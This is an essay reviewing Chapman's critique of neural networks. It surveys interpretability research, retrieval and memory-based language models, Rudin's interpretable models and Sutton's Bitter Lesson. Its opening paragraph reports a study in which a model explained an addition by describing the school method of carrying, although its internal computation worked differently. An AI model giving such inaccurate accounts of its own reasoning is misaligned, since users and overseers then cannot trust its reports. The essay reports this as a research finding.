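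A study of how a language model does arithmetic supports one of Chapman's suspicions. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that computed the last digit, 5. When someone asked how it had got 95, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. This explanation was plausible text about addition, but it had little to do with the steps the model had used. Asking a text generator how it reached an answer is therefore not a reliable way to find out.

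The researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Most of those prompts were short, and even then the tracing captured only part of the computation. Adding two numbers is also a much simpler task than a day's programming.

In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described an attempt to make the networks themselves simpler. They trained small language models with nearly all the weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In one model, they isolated the few parts that determine whether a piece of Python code should close a quotation with a single or a double mark. Those parts could do this with the rest of the model disabled. The drawback is that such a model needs far more computing than an ordinary one to reach the same ability.

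Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, became less ambitious over the same year. In March 2025 it reported on a test of sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's signals into components that people can label. A much simpler statistical method was better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. In December the team announced that it would put less effort into complete reverse engineering and more into methods that help with specific safety problems. Nanda had helped to produce one of the most complete accounts of any network's algorithm, so his team's change of direction suggests how hard it is to do the same for a large model. It doesn't mean that the attempt is hopeless, and a partial method that catches a dangerous request may be more useful to users than a full account of how a network does modular addition.

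### Whether anyone understands them

Some scientists dispute that neural networks are poorly understood. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue that people know how these systems work because people designed and built them. The designers know a network's structure, its purpose and the mathematical function it has to approximate. The researchers add that experts understand many ordinary systems, from pendulums to databases, that also behave in ways nobody can predict. They suspect that talk of mystery mostly helps to sell AI. They don't mention Chapman, who also dislikes mystification, but they would presumably count his claim that networks are "poorly understood" as an example of it.

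Zakai replies that they are right about the goal and the implementation but leave out the algorithm. They ask why understanding one artificial neuron shouldn't amount to understanding thousands. He answers that a group of neurons can do things that no single neuron can. For example, suppose a neuron should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and stay off when both are 0 or both are 1. It switches on when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is above zero. For it to stay off when both inputs are 0, *b* must be zero or less. For it to switch on for either input alone, *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b* must both be positive. Adding these gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* is greater than −*b*, which is at least zero. The neuron therefore also switches on when both inputs are 1, and no choice of weights can prevent it. Three neurons can do the task because of how they are arranged,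 which nobody could read off from the formula for a single neuron. One detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and the last subtracts the second result from the first.

Guest and colleagues also compare networks to databases, and say that what people don't understand is the data inside. Zakai answers that a network can't store all its training data, so it has to compress the data, which requires an algorithm. A chess network might reduce every position to a point total for the pieces, with three points for a knight and five for a rook. Another network trained on the same games might look several moves ahead, and the two would lose to different opponents.

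Zakai's argument is the stronger one for Chapman's purposes. Guest and colleagues' use of "understand" is legitimate, but it leaves out the kind of knowledge a hospital needs if it wants to know when its classifier will fail. Zakai also thinks the ignorance is temporary. As of June 2026, he regarded the algorithms inside language models as an open scientific question on which researchers were making significant progress. In *We Need an Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*, Eberle, Mcgee and colleagues (2025) blame the shortage of studies of these algorithms on the field's preference for improving performance by making models bigger. They propose a systematic programme for forming hypotheses about a model's algorithm and testing them against its internal signals. Their diagnosis is very close to Chapman's, but they want to study and improve neural networks, whereas he wants to replace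 them.

Writers on AI alignment have had a similar argument about whether AI still counts as a science. Nate Soares (So8res, 2023) wrote that AI "used to be a science" because researchers once tried to develop a theory of cognition, whereas most now just train huge networks on huge amounts of data. One LessWrong commenter compared his claim to saying that aerodynamics stopped being a science when people started building planes. A defender of Soares answered that the Wright brothers understood flight much better than anyone understands language models, and that machine learning is closer to ancient cookery or medicine, which had useful recipes but little theory. Chapman would probably agree about the recipes, but he has less reason to miss the old science because he concluded that nearly all of it was false.

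Another commenter raised an objection that applies directly to Chapman, which is that engineers may not need to understand a network well enough to rewrite it as a tidy program in order to be confident of how it will behave. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. A comparable theory of neural networks might give engineers the assurance they need even if nobody ever recovered the networks' algorithms. But pressure is an average over a huge number of molecules, while safety often depends on rare cases, so the theory would have to predict unusual failures as well as typical performance.

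## Replacing neural networks with methods that are better understood

Chapman advises replacing neural networks. He proposes an alternative to language models in "Better text generation with science and engineering", a chapter of *Gradient Dissent*. In the notes to the chapter's audio version, Chapman (2025) writes that "quite different methods" could plausibly fix the defects of today's text generators.

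According to The Browser's *Text Ghost*, a newsletter summary of the chapter, Chapman regards today's text generators as "genre imitation engines, not knowledge bases". They have improved with size, but he thinks this is largely because bigger networks store more facts, though unreliably. He suggests separating language ability from knowledge. A small network would produce fluent text but store very few facts, and would instead retrieve them from a database of text written by people. Keeping facts where people can edit them is an old idea. "Programs with common sense", a 1959 paper by John McCarthy that Chapman uses as a source, proposed a program that people could improve just by telling it things.

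### One question, step by step

When asked where Napoleon was born, an ordinary language model produces the answer from its weights. If it wrongly answers "Paris", nobody can fix the error by editing an entry for his birthplace, because the model has no such entry.

A system of the kind Chapman suggests would first search its database for passages related to a user's question. It might find an encyclopedia article stating that Napoleon was born in Ajaccio, Corsica, on 15 August 1769. The neural network would then receive the question and the article and write a reply based on the article. The user could see both the reply and the article.

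If this system also answers "Paris", the mistake could have several causes. The article may be wrong, in which case an editor can correct it and later answers will draw on the corrected version without any retraining. The search may have found an article about Napoleon III, who was born in Paris. A record of the search would show this, but the cause may be harder to fix, because such searches usually rely on another neural network to judge which passages are relevant. Or the search may have found the right article and the network wrote "Paris" anyway. Comparing the answer with the article would reveal the mistake, but nobody could trace its cause further than the network's weights.

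Some answers require combining facts from different passages. To determine whether Napoleon was older than the Duke of Wellington, who was born around 1 May of the same year, the system has to find both birth dates and compare them. Even if the database supplies both dates correctly, the network can still get the comparison wrong.

The proposal therefore keeps a neural network but uses it for less. It would help most with facts such as birthdays, which Kalai and colleagues showed a model can't work out from patterns, and much less with errors in reading and reasoning.

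Chapman also asks whether better text generators would be "good, or bad", a doubt consistent with the rest of his book. A cheap and accurate text generator would help propagandists too, and whoever controlled the database would decide what the generator presented as fact.

### The evidence Chapman drew on

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021), one of the chapter's sources, describes RETRO, a system that looks up text as it writes. RETRO divides a text into chunks of 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each chunk, it finds similar passages in a database of 1.75 trillion tokens and uses them, along with the text that followed them, to predict what comes next.

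RETRO, with 7.5 billion weights, performed about as well on a broad collection of texts as GPT-3, which had about 25 times as many. After further training on questions and answers, it answered 45.5% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 30.4% for an ordinary model of nearly the same size. Retrieval didn't help with mathematics problems or technical chat logs. Some of the gains on other texts came from copying, because parts of the test texts were also in the database. But RETRO also did better on Wikipedia articles that people had written or heavily edited after the researchers collected their data, so copying can't explain all of the gains.

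Borgeaud and colleagues point out that people can inspect and change the passages RETRO retrieves, which is the advantage Chapman wants. But with retrieval switched off, RETRO did only slightly worse than an ordinary model, so its weights must hold a good deal of knowledge, whereas Chapman has in mind a network that contains little. Even when given relevant passages, RETRO answered more than half of the factual questions incorrectly.

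*Copy Is All You Need* (Lan, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes a more radical system, a program trained to build text by copying phrases from a collection of documents. When no phrase fits, it chooses a single word from an ordinary vocabulary. Human judges compared its continuations of 100 passages with those of a standard model. They preferred the copying program in 48% of cases and the standard model in 28%. The copying program had twice as many weights, though, so the result is less impressive. The judges also assessed whether the text was fluent and informative, not whether it was true. A program could join "Napoleon was born" from one document to "in Paris in 1808" from another and produce a false sentence from two accurate sources.

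Chapman cites *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) as an example of a small, fluent network. Models with around 125 million weights had rarely managed more than a few words of coherent English. Eldan and Li suspected that the range of facts in the training text overwhelmed such models. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words a three- or four-year-old would know. To keep the stories varied, they asked for three randomly chosen words in each. Models with fewer than 10 million weights, trained on these stories, could write several paragraphs of consistent and nearly grammatical prose.

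This is good evidence that fluency takes a far smaller network than people had assumed. Chapman's system would also need a network that can use what it has just read, and the smallest models did worse at this. In one example, a girl asks Alice and Jack their names. A model with 2.5 million weights had Alice reply that her name was Daisy, while one with 33 million got both names right. This is only one example, but a network that gets Alice's name wrong can't be trusted to give Napoleon's birthplace correctly from a text it has just read.

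Later work has questioned why the stories were so easy to learn. According to *Readability ≠ Learnability* (2025), the variety of short word sequences in the training text is a better predictor of what small models learn than whether a child could read the text. The paper also warns against comparing the training of language models to child development without evidence, which is in line with Chapman's criticisms.

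### Models built with external memory

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tested the separation of language and knowledge more directly in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. They moved 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia into a database, each stored as a subject, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birthplace, Ajaccio. They then inserted database lookups into the training text and left the looked-up values out of the error that training reduces. Training therefore rewarded the network for learning when to look up a birthplace and how to word the request, but not for memorising Ajaccio.

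They then asked the models to write short biographies and checked each claim against a trusted source. A model with 382 million weights scored 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, scored 34.0%. The small model did about as well as the ordinary one on general tests of language understanding, and the researchers could make it forget a fact by deleting its entry.

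This is the closest of these experiments to Chapman's proposal, and it supports him on several points. A small network with a database came close to matching one about 18 times its size, and people could read and edit the facts it used. But about two-thirds of the claims in the biographies it wrote were still unsupported. The database supplied individual values and the network wrote everything around them, so it could still invent claims.

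Apple's researchers separated common from rare knowledge in a different way. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) sorted 3.2 billion documents into groups by topic, then divided the groups into smaller and smaller ones. Each group has its own block of extra weights, trained only on that group's documents. To answer a question, the system finds the matching groups and adds their blocks to a small main network.

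A main network of 160 million weights, with another 18 million fetched from memory, performed about as well as an ordinary model more than twice its size. The benefit was greatest for obscure facts. When asked for the atomic numbers of the elements that appeared least often in the training text, an ordinary model with 1.4 billion weights was right 17% of the time. Adding 10% more weights from memory raised this to 83%. However, the comparison counts only the weights in use, and the full memory for the 160-million-weight network held 4.6 billion.

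The drawback for Chapman's purposes is that these memories are themselves weights, so someone who found a wrong atomic number couldn't read its entry in a memory block and correct it. Pouransari and colleagues suggest that people could remove knowledge by deleting a block, and they report early tests of blocking memories. The method reduces the computing resources needed to run a model, but it doesn't make the model's knowledge much easier to check.

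It is also unclear how far knowledge can be separated from thinking. Sean Goedecke, a software blogger, describes the appeal of a model small enough to run constantly on a phone, looking up whatever it needs. The main objection he gives is that reasoning may require a lot of background knowledge. Someone who reads that Jack was hungry, for example, doesn't look up whether hungry people want food. Zhao and colleagues separate out only specific facts, so their network must still store the general knowledge that people have mothers and birthplaces. That seems sensible for biographies, but a doctor or a programmer relies on thousands of specific facts without knowing in advance which will matter.

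Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, sees another obstacle. In a 2024 post that Simon Willison reproduces on his blog, he says that examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. He expects models to get larger before they can get smaller, because developers need large models to rewrite the data in a better form. The small-model experiments fit this pattern. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories, and GPT-4o labelled the first thousand documents for the Wikipedia database. Chapman's alternative may be possible, but attempts to build it have so far relied on the technology he wants to replace.

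### Simple models for serious decisions

Chapman's advice to prefer understood methods applies to more than text generators. In the chapter summaries at Play Podcasts, he writes that enforcing engineering norms on AI could make systems "considerably safer". The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a stronger case for a narrower version of his advice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), which does not discuss Chapman.

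Rudin objects to the common practice of building a model that nobody can follow and then adding a second one to explain it. If the second model always matched the first, people could use it alone, and if it doesn't, it will sometimes mislead them. She thinks courts and hospitals should instead use models simple enough to read.

Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin and her colleagues used a computer to find a short list of rules for predicting new arrests within two years. Its three rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. On records from Broward County in Florida, these rules were about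 as accurate as COMPAS.

A defendant can check such a list and point out that the court has counted an offence twice. The public can also see that it treats young men differently and argue about whether that is fair. But both methods are right only about two times in three, and a model that people can understand may still not be good enough to justify locking someone up. Neural networks are also not the reason COMPAS is secret. The example is stronger evidence against needless complexity and secrecy, which Chapman also dislikes, than against backpropagation.

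Rudin's claim holds best for tables in which each column already means something, such as age, blood pressure or number of convictions. With such data, many different models often achieve nearly the same accuracy, so there is a good chance that one of them is simple. The claim is weaker for photographs, sound and ordinary text. The brightness of one pixel means almost nothing, so a person or a program has to turn millions of pixels into useful features. Rudin helped to develop an image classifier whose answers are justified by matches between parts of a picture and parts of training pictures, such as the head of a particular bird. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary classifiers, but it was still a neural network trained with backpropagation.

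### Surrounding the network with ordinary code

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, proposed a compromise called "cognitive emulation" in 2023. Its founders wanted to build systems that work through a task in steps a person could follow. Engineers would use ordinary code wherever possible and put limits on what each neural network could do. The company called the parts nobody understands "magic" and wanted to minimize them.

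Suppose a business wants to pay its invoices automatically. A neural network could read the amount from each scanned page, since ordinary code is bad at reading crumpled paper. Ordinary code could then compare the amount with the original order and refuse any payment above £1,000 without a manager's approval. The network might still misread an invoice, but that mistake alone could not cause a payment above the limit.

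This design goes further than checking a finished answer because it limits the network's part in producing the answer. It suits paying invoices because people already know the steps. Nobody can write down the steps for finding a new mathematical proof or judging whether a novel is any good, and those are the jobs people most want a capable AI to do. Steps that are safe individually can also be unsafe together. For example, a thousand payments of £999 would each pass the test but would total £999,000.

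### The Bitter Lesson

The strongest objection to all these plans comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which Chapman lists among his sources, Sutton argues that researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps for a while, but then a more general method overtakes the program by using more computation.

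Sutton's first example is chess. Researchers had tried to program in human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs containing knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later beat the statistical methods. Sutton concludes that researchers should concentrate on search and learning, the two methods that seem to keep improving as computers get faster.

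If Sutton is right, a hand-designed replacement for neural networks may be easy to understand and still lose to a larger network a few years later. The robotics researcher Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that machine learning still relied on human design. Image classifiers succeeded partly because people designed networks that could recognise an object anywhere in a picture, and people also had to choose and label the training data. Brooks added that computing power would not keep getting cheaper at the old rate, and that its energy use mattered.

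Results since 2019 support Sutton on the main point, though Brooks is right that people still design a great deal. The strongest AI systems are enormous neural networks that learn from very broad collections of data. Such systems wrote the proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026. Anyone who predicted in 2019 that success would come from programming in a theory of how mathematicians think would have been badly wrong.

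The objection applies less to retrieval than to hand-written rules, because retrieval can also make use of more computing and storage. RETRO improved greatly as its database grew from 4 billion tokens to 1.7 trillion. The objection applies more to the structure that people impose on knowledge in such systems. A database of subjects, relations and values can record Napoleon's birthplace but has no obvious place for why he lost at Waterloo. Zhao and colleagues compared their method, which uses a structured database, with giving an ordinary model whole Wikipedia articles. With models of about 355 million weights, the articles worked much better for completing factual statements (75.8% to 58.7%). The database did slightly better for biographies (23.9% to 20.1%).

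Sutton's argument is about which methods perform best, while Chapman also wants to know how a system will fail. Someone can accept the Bitter Lesson and still choose the weaker program for a job where failure would do serious harm. A court that used Rudin's three rules would lose almost no accuracy. Switching to a small text generator with a database could sacrifice much more performance, since none of these experiments tested whether such a system could do a day's programming or original mathematics.

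Developers have mostly kept large networks and connected them to search engines, databases, calculators and proof checkers. A chatbot that looks up Napoleon and links to the article gives its user some of the traceability Chapman wanted. But the network also has information about Napoleon stored in its weights, and its answer may come from that possibly incorrect information even when the article is correct.
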